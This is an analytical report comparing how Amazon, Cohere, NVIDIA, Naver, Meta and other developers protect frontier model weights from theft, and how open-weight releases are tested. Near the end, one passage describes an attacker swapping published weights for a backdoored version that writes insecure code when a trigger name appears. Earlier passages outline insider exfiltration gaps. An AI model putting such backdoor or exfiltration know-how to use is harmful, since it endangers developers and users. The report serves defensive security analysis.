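Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for the Paris summit in February 2025. Most of the framework's detail on security is about AWS, the company's cloud business.

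In an ordinary cloud, a thief might bribe an administrator, who may be able to log in to the software that divides a server among customers and read a model's weights from there. Amazon's Nitro system moves that software's work onto separate hardware, and Amazon designed it so that no operator can log in to this hardware or to the server's main board. Amazon says outside security reviewers have confirmed the design. Their review is better evidence than the company's word, but reviewing a design does not test it with an attempted theft.

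Attackers could also target checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers regularly save during training. Amazon encrypts its checkpoints and protects the keys with a separate service. That service runs on hardware certified to a US government standard, and operators can't log in to it either. Someone who copied a disk couldn't read the data without permission to use the key.

To reach model data, an Amazon engineer must belong to the right permission group, use a computer that Amazon manages, and log in with a hardware token, so a stolen password alone wouldn't be enough. Staff must log in again at least once a day, and Amazon automatically cuts off any computer that shows signs of compromise. It also updates the permission groups automatically when people change jobs or go off call, so they don't keep old permissions.

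These defences do much less against a dishonest engineer who works on the model, because that person belongs to the group, has a token and is allowed to decrypt the files. Amazon's remaining protections are background checks, monitoring for unusual access, and rules that require two people for every change to Amazon's code and for some "more sensitive operations". Amazon doesn't say whether copying a model's weights is one of those operations. If it isn't, one engineer might be able to take the file before anyone responds to the alert.

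Amazon also allows "local, temporary copies of model data" for experiments and testing, as long as staff encrypt them. Amazon may mean copies on another server rather than on a laptop. Still, the practice is hard to reconcile with RAND's advice to keep all copies on a few monitored systems.

Amazon doesn't cite RAND's scale, but its practices can be compared with some of the controls on it.

| RAND level | Control RAND asks for | What Amazon describes |
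|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A second factor at login | Hardware token, at least once a day |
| SL2 | A dedicated system for encryption keys | Key service on certified hardware |
| SL2 | Weights on servers, never on laptops | Encrypted local copies allowed for experiments |
| SL3 | A programme against insider threats | Background checks, monitoring and an insider threat team |
| SL3 | Approval by more than one person for the most sensitive actions | Two-person rules that may not cover copying weights |
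| SL3 | Access only through software that makes copying difficult | Not described |
| SL4 | Confidential computing | "Confidential computing properties" in Nitro servers |
| SL4 | A physical limit on how fast data can leave | Not mentioned |

An SL4 control doesn't compensate for a missing control at SL2 or SL3, and even the entry on confidential computing is uncertain. Amazon mentions encrypted memory for systems built on Graviton, its general-purpose processor, but not for the Trainium chips and GPUs that do most of the computation in training and running a large model. RAND intended confidential computing to protect weights during computation, but Nitro may only keep operators out.

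Amazon may have filled these gaps without saying so publicly. In October 2025 it answered a G7 questionnaire that asks how a company limits access to unreleased weights, how often it reviews its security, and whether it has an insider threat programme. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon answers all three questions with a general sentence about strong foundations and a reference to the framework, which doesn't specify how often Amazon reviews its security.

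### Is a list of controls better than a security tier?

There is a good case for Amazon's approach, because a thief has to get past the actual controls, whatever the company calls its level of security. Microsoft promises "robust baseline" protection without listing what it includes, and G42 doesn't list encryption until its third level. Amazon already has its controls in place, before any of its models has become dangerous, and an auditor could check most of them, for instance by trying to log in without a token.

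The controls also back each other up, as *Foundational Security Practices*, guidance from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends. An attacker who steals a password still needs the token, and a stolen disk can't be decrypted without the key. Amazon may well protect its weights better today than some companies that have published more ambitious security tiers.

Outsiders can't judge whether Amazon's controls are enough, because that depends on who is trying to steal the weights. The controls would probably stop a criminal who had bought an engineer's password. They might not stop an intelligence agency that had found an unknown flaw in Nitro or placed one of its own people on the model team. Amazon tracks dozens of advanced hacking groups and has governments as customers, so it must think about attacks by states, but it hasn't committed to keeping them out. If a state stole the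 weights of one of Amazon's own Nova models, critics could say its security had failed, but they would struggle to show that it had broken a promise.

If Amazon named the attacker it plans to defend against, its own testers would also have a standard to test against. The company runs simulated attacks, but its framework doesn't define what would count as failure.

Amazon also doesn't make clear how firmly it is committed to the list. It calls the controls "existing" and "current" practices and promises that security for its frontier models "will build on" them. It could probably replace one control with another without breaking that promise.

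A company can describe both its controls and the attackers they are meant to stop. An example framework by METR sets the security goals of RAND's SL3 as a minimum, requires stronger security as models become riskier, and lists measures such as encrypting the weights. Amazon could do the same by adding a sentence or two. It may have named the attackers it plans for privately, in a Security Goal written for the EU Code.

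### What does Amazon promise for a dangerous model?

Amazon will add "Security Measures" to prevent unauthorised access to a model's weights and guardrails if tests show that the model has reached a threshold. It doesn't list these measures, choose a security level for them or say which attackers they should stop. An appendix describes today's controls as a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that Amazon is developing for models at the thresholds and beyond. Amazon is therefore preparing stronger security before its models reach the thresholds, whereas Magic promises to act only after it sees evidence of danger.

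Amazon tests models during training and before launch, but it promises only that it won't deploy a dangerous model until the safeguards are in place. METR doesn't count Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting development. Amazon could therefore keep training a model that had crossed a threshold while only its current controls protected the weights. This matters less than it would at a company with weak everyday security.

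Amazon sends the test results to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment. It helps that the chief security officer, who is responsible for preventing theft, learns of a dangerous result directly. Amazon then tests the model again to check whether the safeguards are adequate. Its example of an adequate safeguard is one that stops malicious users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and it doesn't describe a test of whether someone could steal the weights.

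### Has a Nova model crossed a threshold?

Amazon staff have published evaluations of two Nova models under the framework. Neither model crossed a threshold, so the promise of extra security did not apply.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) reports that an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, put 120 biology questions to the model. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. The experts gave the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model's ability was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. METR reviewed the evidence on automated AI research and found that the model was below the threshold for that risk too.

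*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study of the later model, by Nemesys, with nearly 800 participants. The study placed the model below the overall threshold for weapons but found "a meaningful performance uplift" in planning a radiological attack. The model also scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the average for expert virologists. Neither result shows that the model reached Amazon's threshold, which requires that it enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

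Amazon responded to the radiological finding by improving its filters and monitoring, neither of which would hinder someone with a stolen copy of the model. Krishna and colleagues don't mention any change to the security of the weights, and the framework didn't require one below the threshold. Amazon has only one threshold for each kind of danger, so a model can become considerably more useful to an attacker without any new promise taking effect.

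The 2025 evaluation is also a weak guide to the danger of theft because some of Nova Premier's safeguards were on during the tests. In one hacking exercise, content filters stopped the model before it produced a working attack, and Amazon's security team based its favourable conclusion partly on the model's guardrails. METR noted that filters had also been active in some of the AI research scenarios and recommended repeating certain tests without them. Results with safeguards on may understate the capabilities a thief would get. Microsoft and Meta avoid this problem by rating models without safeguards.

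Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, which made the first review due by February 2026. The evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, from late January 2026, still cites the 2025 text, and no revised edition seems to have appeared since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not Amazon, as developers that published and updated fuller frameworks. Amazon may still have kept its promise, because it promised to update the text only "as necessary" and could have reviewed it without changing anything.

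### Who answers for other developers' weights on Amazon's cloud?

Amazon's framework covers frontier models "developed by Amazon". Its thresholds and promise of extra security don't apply to other companies' models that run on Amazon's cloud, such as Anthropic's Claude. Some of these may be more capable than Amazon's Nova and more attractive to thieves.

Responsibility for cybersecurity controls falls first on the developer. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025, Anthropic had to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The Future of Life Institute index refers to a version 3.0 of that policy, so the clause may have changed. California's law and the EU Code also place their duties on the company that develops or provides the model, not on a company merely for owning the data centre.

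Hosted weights benefit from Amazon's general security. For example, all the AI servers in AWS use Nitro, so Amazon's operators shouldn't be able to log in and read another company's model. But a developer decides which of its own employees can open its files, and Amazon can't correct a bad decision. The developer also depends on hardware and staff that it doesn't control. If a thief got in through a flaw in Nitro, Anthropic might fail its own standard because of Amazon's mistake, even though Amazon wouldn't have violated its own framework. The two companies' contracts probably cover such a case, but they aren't public commitments.

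### Cohere's enterprise security

Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments, and it wrote its framework for these customers (Cohere, 2025). The company announced the framework on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit. It appears never to have revised the text, since its *Industry-leading AI security and data protection* page still presents the framework as "the first published version".

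Cohere lists security controls familiar to most large technology companies. It monitors its network and its staff's computers, reviews and tests its code, and pays outsiders who find flaws. Staff need more than a password to log in, can open only what their role requires, and get some permissions only for the time they need them. The company also aligns its security with SOC 2 Type II, which xAI cites too. The threats it lists include insiders, malware and phishing, but Cohere doesn't say how skilled or well funded an attacker it expects to stop.

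Cohere says in brackets that it restricts internal access to unreleased weights "even more strenuously" than access to other things, which is its only measure specific to weights. The phrase shows that Cohere treats weights as especially valuable. An auditor could check that fewer people can open the weights than can open ordinary files, but not whether the number is small enough.

The word "internal" is an important limit because Cohere also lets customers run its models on their own premises or in their own private cloud, where Cohere has no access and someone else secures the machines that hold the weights. Cohere packages these models with the software that runs them and hires outside testers to attack the packages before significant releases. It lists "model theft" as a risk during data preparation and training, but not after deployment, when many customers may hold copies. Cohere also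 offers Command A+, which it calls its most powerful language model yet, as open source, so those weights don't need guarding.

Cohere says it has no thresholds because it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and it argues that research on catastrophic risks is immature. It writes that studies of biological weapons look at access to information, neglect the other steps an attacker would need to take, and don't systematically compare language models with the internet. This criticism was reasonable in early 2025, when there were few large studies. It is weaker now that Amazon, for one, has published the results of a study with nearly 800 participants, although that study measured help with planning, not a completed attack.

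Cohere also rates the likelihood of malicious uses such as writing malware as low "in enterprise contexts", because businesses control what their employees do with company software. Those controls don't cover a thief, so the low rating doesn't apply to a stolen copy of the model.

Cohere considers a model safe and secure enough to launch if tests show no significant decline from the models it has already launched. This prevents security from getting worse, but a much more dangerous model could pass with the same protection as the last one. Cohere signed the EU Code, so it would need a Security Goal and stronger tiers if it offered a model with systemic risk in the EU.

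### NVIDIA's "essential personnel"

NVIDIA, best known for its chips, also develops AI models and publishes many of them. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), in the edition that applies from August 2025, states that the company is not developing any frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced in existence. Under this definition, NVIDIA's models could match the most advanced ones without counting as frontier models.

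If a model shows frontier abilities before deployment, NVIDIA "will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" and put "rigorous security protocols" in place. The phrase "essential personnel" limits access somewhat, much like "core research team" in Meta's first framework. But NVIDIA doesn't say how long the initial restriction lasts or what would end it. The restriction also begins only after the model has shown those abilities, when earlier checkpoints may already be on systems that many people can access.

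NVIDIA says it doesn't list more controls because it has too many different models to match specific controls to risks and enforce them everywhere. Engineering teams instead choose their own controls, with more oversight for riskier models. NVIDIA sorts models into five risk categories. A frontier model belongs in the highest, where an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed assessment. This approach is sensible for a company that makes software for both shops and robots.

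Under this system, teams can move a model from the highest category to the next one by using technical controls to restrict it to a narrow, well-tested use. The head of a business unit can then approve it. This is a problem when the risk is theft, because a thief could remove the restriction from a stolen copy. The weights may therefore need as much protection as before.

The scoring is also a problem. NVIDIA gives each hazard a score of up to 64 by multiplying three numbers, each with a maximum of four, for how likely the hazard is, how severe it is, and how hard it is to detect or predict. Severity depends only on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins, not on how many people it affects. If NVIDIA considered a theft very unlikely, the likelihood would be one and the total could be at most 16, whether the stolen model summarises emails or could help design a nerve agent. The risk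 categories partly make up for this, but a team that used the scores to decide how well to protect weights could badly underrate the theft of the more dangerous model.

### Naver and the remaining signatories

According to METR's comparison, Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons. In the passage METR quotes, Naver writes that it should deploy AI systems only if safeguards have "proven effective", and that it should keep monitoring them afterwards. Both promises are about systems in use. METR counts Naver among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development. Under this framework, Naver could therefore keep a dangerous model unreleased without having to secure its weights.

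The quoted passage gives no reason for leaving out model weights. Naver may have been thinking about harm from its own products, since theft matters mainly to a company that considers what others could do with its model. The omission doesn't mean that Naver neglects security, and the Seoul text mentions weight security only as an example of a safeguard.

Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's comparison altogether. METR (2025) had already listed the same twelve frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, so nobody joined the list during the rest of that year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated web page, gives the position of the other eight:

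| Signatory | What METR's page records |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection AI | No framework |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | No framework |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance, but no framework for severe risks |
| Samsung Electronics | A safety framework for on-device AI |

MiniMax and 01.AI had only days to meet the deadline, but the other six, which AGORA lists as original signatories, had nine months. Mistral's absence stands out because RAND had cited a leak of one of its models.

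METR's page doesn't record whether IBM's summary or Samsung's framework mentions weights. Samsung's case would be unusual either way, because on-device AI puts a copy of the weights on every phone or other device the company sells. Limits on staff access can protect only the versions it hasn't shipped yet.

Some of the eight may have published a framework since December 2025, now that California's law and the EU Code require some developers to write one.

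## What would each framework require for the same dangerous model?

The frameworks are hard to compare because each developer uses its own thresholds, levels and names. Applying all nine to the same model makes the differences easier to see. Suppose testers find, before release, that a model would give a person with a general science degree meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The help goes beyond what the person could find online, and the testers measured it without the model's safeguards. The developer plans to offer the model only through a paid interface and keep the weights to itself.

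Most developers wrote their biology thresholds with a case like this in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the thresholds published by then as "slight variations" on the question of whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Those variations can still determine whether the weights get any extra protection.

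### Does the model cross a threshold?

Microsoft's framework fits the example best. A model scores high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a "medium-skilled actor's" ability to develop and deliver a known threat, and Microsoft's example of medium skill is a STEM education. The example model therefore probably scores high, but two points are unclear.

The testers found that the model helps a graduate make the weapon, but Microsoft's definition of the high level also mentions delivering it. The medium level covers help for someone with PhD-level knowledge of the field, so the model falls between the two levels. A careful assessor would presumably choose high.

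The other doubt is whether a filter on the paid interface could lower the model's score. Microsoft scores models before adding safeguards, but its assessors may also consider "the impact of potential system-level mitigations", such as this filter, when they decide which level a model has reached. If the filter lowered the score, the weights would get less protection, even though a thief could run them without it. Microsoft probably doesn't intend this, but its wording allows it.

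Meta's first chemical and biological outcome is the spread of "known medium-impact" weapons to "low and moderate skill actors". The model only has to be "a material factor", so meaningful help is probably enough for a high rating. Meta's second outcome covers high-impact weapons, but only for highly skilled actors. Read literally, helping a graduate make a high-impact weapon matches neither outcome, though Meta would surely count it. It is also unclear whether the model would be rated high or critical, because Meta counts scenarios involving stolen weights towards a critical rating.

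To cross Amazon's threshold, the model must enable a "non-subject matter expert" to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Someone with a general science degree is probably not a subject-matter expert, but meaningful help is much less than reliable success, so the testers' finding alone probably doesn't put the model over the threshold. Amazon would need to know how often people succeed with the model's help, and whether they could also deploy what they made.

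G42's threshold, as METR quotes it, involves "enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon". A physics graduate may fit that description. Someone who studied biology for three years has more than introductory experience, so the testers would have to check whether the model also helps people with less training. "Enabling" is ambiguous too, because it could mean making the weapon possible or just making it easier to develop.

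Magic's requirements may depend on the weapon. Its example is a non-expert who can "synthesize a viable pandemic agent" with the model's help, which may not cover weapons such as anthrax that don't spread easily between people. But METR's excerpts show that Magic calls its capability levels illustrative and lists biological weapons only as a potential concern. Its security promise depends on whether the model is "proficient", which gives the company a lot of room to decide whether the promise applies.

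The other four developers have no published biology threshold that changes how they protect weights:

- xAI used to have a number. In the August 2025 version that METR quotes, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions before deployment. The June 2026 version has no such number. This fits the Future of Life Institute's complaint that updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The old number measured refusals, however, so it wouldn't have shown what a thief could do with the weights.
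- Simkin and colleagues list biological weapons among the hazards of frontier models, but NVIDIA's limit on access to weights depends on whether a model has frontier abilities. A model that was dangerous but no better than its rivals might not trigger it.
- Cohere has no capability thresholds, and METR's summary of the risks it covers doesn't mention biological weapons.
- Naver covers biochemical weapons as a form of misuse but makes no promise about weights.

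### What protection would the weights get?

The table applies the latest version of each framework to the example. Microsoft, Meta and xAI revised theirs in 2026, while the other six date from 2025 or earlier.

| Developer | Trigger | Tier | Named attacker | Use of RAND | Main controls | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Medium-skilled actor": probably met | High | Most cybercrime groups and insider threats | A benchmark, with no level chosen | Restricted access, layered controls, encryption, simulated thefts | Release waits for the security |
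| Meta | "Low and moderate skill actors": probably met | High, possibly critical | Not named | None | "Heightened" access controls; protections against tampering and exfiltration | Release waits, but unclear whether the upgrade must be finished |
| G42 | "Introductory biology experience": depends on the degree | Level 2 if met | Malicious people and groups, including state-sponsored ones | None | Permissions by role, separate networks, simulated attacks | Development stops if level 2 isn't ready |
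| Amazon | "Non-subject matter expert": probably not met | None below the threshold | Not named | None | Current controls, such as encryption and hardware tokens | Release can go ahead; it would wait if the threshold were met |
| Magic | "Proficient": unclear | One set of extra measures | Non-state actors, "eventually" states | Source of its measures, with no level chosen | Stronger access controls, divided systems | Measures begin; no clear rule that release must wait |
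| xAI | No published threshold | Same security for every model | Non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others | None | Encryption, role-based access, monitoring | Release only if xAI accepts the risk |
| Cohere | None | None | Insiders, with no skill level given | None | General access controls, stricter for unreleased weights | No extra security |
| NVIDIA | Frontier abilities: not settled by the biology result | Highest risk category if frontier | Not named | None | Access for "essential personnel", "rigorous" protocols | A committee must approve the risk assessment |
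| Naver | None for weights | None | Not named | None | None for weights | Release waits for misuse safeguards only |

Microsoft and Meta would probably have to strengthen their security because of the finding, and G42 and Magic might have to. Amazon, Cohere and xAI may have made stricter promises privately to the EU's AI Office, which the table can't show.

Now suppose the security team needs three more months to finish the upgrade, but the model is otherwise ready to sell. Microsoft would have to delay the launch, because it requires security measures to be in place before it deploys a high-scoring model. G42 would have to stop improving the model, because it promised to have level 2 security in place before a model reached the threshold. Presumably it couldn't launch the model either, though its rule on missing security measures is about development.

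Meta promises only to "initiate protocols" by its deadline, so it could argue that it had met the deadline on the day the work began. Its framework is much more precise about refusals. As an illustration, Meta would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to trick it. The framework has no comparable figure for how hard the weights must be to steal.

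Those refusal tests also assume that the weights stay with Meta. If a model is offered only through an interface, Meta tests its safeguards against attackers who can send it prompts. Meta considers attackers who can retrain the model only if it plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, but someone who stole the weights could retrain it too.

Amazon could launch during the three months if it decided the model was below its threshold. If the model was above it, Amazon would need appropriate safeguards before launching. METR doesn't count Magic among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, so Magic might be able to launch while still building its protections. xAI, Cohere and Naver wouldn't have promised an upgrade. NVIDIA would have to restrict access to a frontier model straight away, but it hasn't said whether it could launch before finishing its "rigorous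 security protocols".

The frameworks leave so much to interpretation that an outsider often couldn't predict what the developer would do. Numerical risk limits would help, but *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that almost none of the twelve published frameworks give a number for how much risk the company will accept.

### What if the model also helps a state weapons programme?

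If the testers find that the model would also help a government's weapons scientists, that government has a strong reason to steal it, and far more money and skill than a criminal gang. Security should therefore rise, probably to RAND's SL4 or SL5.

Microsoft rates a model critical if it helps experts develop a "highly dangerous novel threat", but medium if it helps them with a known weapon. If the state programme only wanted to make a known weapon faster, the model would stay at high because of the original finding about graduates. Microsoft does not say which attackers a critical model's security must stop.

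Meta's framework has separate outcomes for well-resourced groups that make high-impact weapons and groups that develop new ones. But a model is rated high if deploying it would contribute to any of the framework's outcomes, so the required security would change only if the new finding also raised the model's rating to critical.

G42's framework contradicts itself, so the required level is unclear. It describes level 3 as suitable for models approaching abilities that "could uplift state programs", but its biology threshold requires only level 2, even though that threshold also covers the design of new weapons with much greater potential for damage.

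Amazon's weapons threshold concerns only non-experts. A model could be extremely useful to a state's scientists without crossing it, so the security Amazon promises wouldn't change. Magic does count helping an expert make a "novel biological threat", but that leads to the same measures as before. Finding that the model also helps experts wouldn't change what xAI, Cohere, NVIDIA or Naver promises about weights either.

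Developers can set a separate threshold for this danger. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025 had one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds and another for "moderately resourced state programs".

### What if it automates AI research?

Now suppose the model has the original biology ability and can also do the work of AI researchers. Whoever stole it could use it to build better models, including more dangerous ones.

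Microsoft would raise the security to critical if the model could "fully automate" AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. If it could only do most coding tasks as well as experts, it would be rated high, the rating it already has because of the biology finding.

The security Meta would require depends on further analysis. Meta first checks whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. It then tests whether the model can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or whether AI progress is accelerating substantially. One sign of acceleration would be models reaching the top of new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication. If a model appears to contribute to a threat scenario, Meta reviews it further and rates it high or critical. That rating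 could change the required security, but Meta's wording is hardly stronger for critical models than for high ones.

The change would matter most at Amazon. A model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, even if the biology result didn't. Before release, Amazon would then have to add security measures that it hasn't specified. A model that made human researchers five times faster without replacing them might not cross the threshold. Google DeepMind, by contrast, recommends stronger security once a model has substantially accelerated AI development.

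Magic's extra measures would clearly apply if the model could replace high-level machine learning researchers, whatever the company decided about biology. G42 has no threshold for automated research, although its online summary mentions "autonomous operation" as a possible future addition. xAI doesn't mention automated AI research in its framework, and it applies the same security to every model anyway. Cohere and Naver have no stronger protection to apply, and NVIDIA's limit on access would still depend on whether the model counted as frontier.

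### "High" and "critical" mean different things

Microsoft and Meta both rate models high or critical, but by different criteria. Microsoft gives a model a higher rating if it helps less skilled people or makes a worse weapon possible. Meta's rating depends mainly on whether the danger begins with deployment or already during development.

The same test result can therefore get different ratings. If a model made it much easier for someone with little scientific training to make and use a known biological weapon, Microsoft would rate it critical. Meta might rate it only high, because its first biological outcome already covers people with low skill and the danger begins with deployment.

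The frameworks also use different terms for the same person. The science graduate in the example is "medium-skilled" in Microsoft's terms and probably a "non-subject matter expert" in Amazon's. OpenAI, whose framework METR also quotes, uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A reader who saw only these terms might think OpenAI was worried about a much less capable person than Microsoft was.

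The ratings are even less useful for comparing security. A customer who learned that Microsoft and Meta both rated a model high would know that Microsoft promised to stop most cybercrime groups, but not which attackers Meta planned for. Amazon might not rate the same model as dangerous, even if it protected the weights better.

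## What can weight security mean when a developer publishes the weights?

All these promises assume that the developer wants to keep its weights secret. But most of the nine companies have published some of their models, and nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. These companies still have other weights to protect, including stronger models and versions without safety training. Because nobody can recall a published model, the main decision about the security of its weights is whether to publish them.

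### Why a developer can't take weights back

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, and anyone could download it from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Other companies offer their own versions. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a converted copy, available in a form that stores each parameter in about four bits to save memory.

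If Meta deleted its official pages tomorrow, these copies would remain. Meta could sue people who broke the licence, but that would hardly deter a criminal gang or a foreign government. Meta also couldn't fix the existing copies. If researchers discovered a simple trick for getting weapons instructions out of the model, Meta could publish a corrected version, but anyone who wanted the instructions would keep the old one.

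Publication spreads a model much further than theft usually does, because a thief has reasons to keep the file private. One benefit of publication over theft is that researchers and defenders get the model at the same time as everyone else. Another is that the developer can choose which version to release and train it to be safer first, while a thief takes whichever version is on the server.

### What have the nine developers published?

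Meta became known in AI for its open-weight models. It launched the Llama family in February 2023, and the Future of Life Institute still listed Llama 4 Maverick as a fully published frontier model in 2025. Meta changed course on 8 April 2026, a day after publishing its new framework, when it announced a proprietary model in *Introducing Muse Spark*. *Life After Llama* reports that this worried developers who had built their projects on Llama.

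Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta did so about nine weeks later. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

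Three days before the open release, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it offers only through its programming interface and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has since said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

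Amazon has published the weights of a model called Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it the best American model with downloadable weights on 3 December. Meta had claimed that position for Muse Spark Open seven weeks earlier.

xAI has published older models and kept newer ones. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, Grok 1 was open and Grok 4 was not. Cohere goes further than Meta by opening Command A+, the model it calls its most powerful. NVIDIA's Nemotron, Microsoft's Phi and Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED models are also available for download.

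### What is left to protect?

A developer that plans to publish a model still has to guard it until then, partly because the final tests may show that it is too dangerous to release. The developer can then keep the model private only if nobody has already taken it. Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and did so in October. Someone who stole the weights in between would have got the model without the extra safety training that Meta gave the published version.

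The stronger models used to develop a published one may need more protection than the published model did. Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distillation, using its closed Muse Spark model as the teacher. It also plans to use Muse Wonder to develop more specialised models. Losing Muse Wonder's weights would be more dangerous than losing those of a small model for laptops. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Wonder, without safeguards, poses a high chemical and biological risk. If Meta treats that as a high rating, its promise of "heightened access controls" applies to Muse Wonder's weights.

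Developers also keep model versions they never intend to release. Before developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, it is a base model that will often attempt whatever a user asks. Developers may also remove the refusals to find out what a model can do, and Meta lists "refusal-free" versions among its testing methods.

When Meta is considering publishing a model, it trains it further in a dangerous field, such as biology or hacking, to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. If this training works well, Meta's servers hold a more dangerous version than the one the public would receive. Stealing that version would save a thief the time and expertise needed to do the same training. A developer should therefore guard such a version as strictly as its most dangerous closed model, or delete it after the tests. Meta doesn't mention a separate rule for these versions in its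 framework.

The published files also need protection, though from tampering rather than copying. An attacker who got into the developer's account on a download site could replace the weights with a version with a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a certain company's name appears. Thousands of users might install it before anyone noticed. The developer can reduce this risk by limiting who may change the files and by signing them cryptographically so users can check that they have the original.

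A signature on the original files can't verify a converted copy. Unsloth's conversion changes the contents of the files, so users can't compare them directly with Meta's and have to trust Unsloth. Unsloth has tens of thousands of followers on Hugging Face and a reputation to lose, unlike a malicious uploader with a similar-looking page. Meta can't secure files on other people's accounts.

### Testing a model before an open release

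A developer that publishes a model's weights has to get its safety tests right the first time and include in them what the model could do after other people retrain it.

Meta's framework takes this into account. It treats an open release as a separate kind of deployment and tests for it differently:

| | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers Meta assumes | People who send prompts and try to trick the model | Also people who can retrain the model |
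| Tests for hacking ability | The model with helpful software and tools | The same, plus fine-tuning |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge | May include versions without refusals | Also extra training in the dangerous field |
| Allowance for restricted access | Meta considers the narrower availability and the protection against unauthorised access | None |

Meta also applies the rules in the right-hand column, except the last, when customers can fine-tune a closed model.

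Meta's risk rating for a model can depend on how the company plans to release it. Meta starts its hacking tests with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds on fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the risk high and won't deploy the model until it has run more realistic tests. If a model reached 70% in its best category as it stands and 80% after fine-tuning, Meta could offer it through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning, but would have to run the more realistic tests before publishing the weights.

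Fine-tuning for such a test has to be a serious attempt to make the model dangerous. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes a good example. OpenAI tried to make its open model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with access to web browsing, and on security challenges in a programming environment. The model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high level for biological risk.

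This kind of test gives only an estimate, because attackers may use better training methods or more data than the testers did, and they can keep trying for years. A result like OpenAI's therefore supports a release best when the model stays well below the danger level. If OpenAI's model had ended up just below that level, a modest improvement in training methods could have made the published model dangerous.

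### How did Muse Spark Open pass?

Meta rated the first two Muse Spark models high for chemical and biological risk, and it may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk. For a closed model, those safeguards include filters on Meta's own servers. An open model comes only with the safeguards trained into its weights, and users can try to train these away. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building models, supplies tools for retraining Muse Spark Open. These tools are useful to honest developers, and a serious safety test would have to use them or equally good ones.

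Meta writes in its announcement that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, that the results showed "strong safeguards", and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. This could be true if Meta removed enough dangerous knowledge that retraining can't easily bring it back, or if it made the refusals unusually hard to remove. Meta may also have decided that the need for laboratory access and restricted materials would still stop most attackers, since its framework allows testers to consider such barriers.

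These explanations would justify very different amounts of confidence. Hard-to-remove refusals would be a considerable advance, because in 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on the open models from Meta, OpenAI or Google. Meta doesn't specify in its announcement which explanation applies. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises that a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

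The framework calls for a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so a short delay may be within the rules. A delay would matter more for an open model, because critics who found a flaw in the report could only warn people, whereas they could still persuade Meta to withdraw a closed model. It would make more sense for Meta to publish the full report before the weights. Meta also calls the framework the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so it may have renamed or revised the April version.

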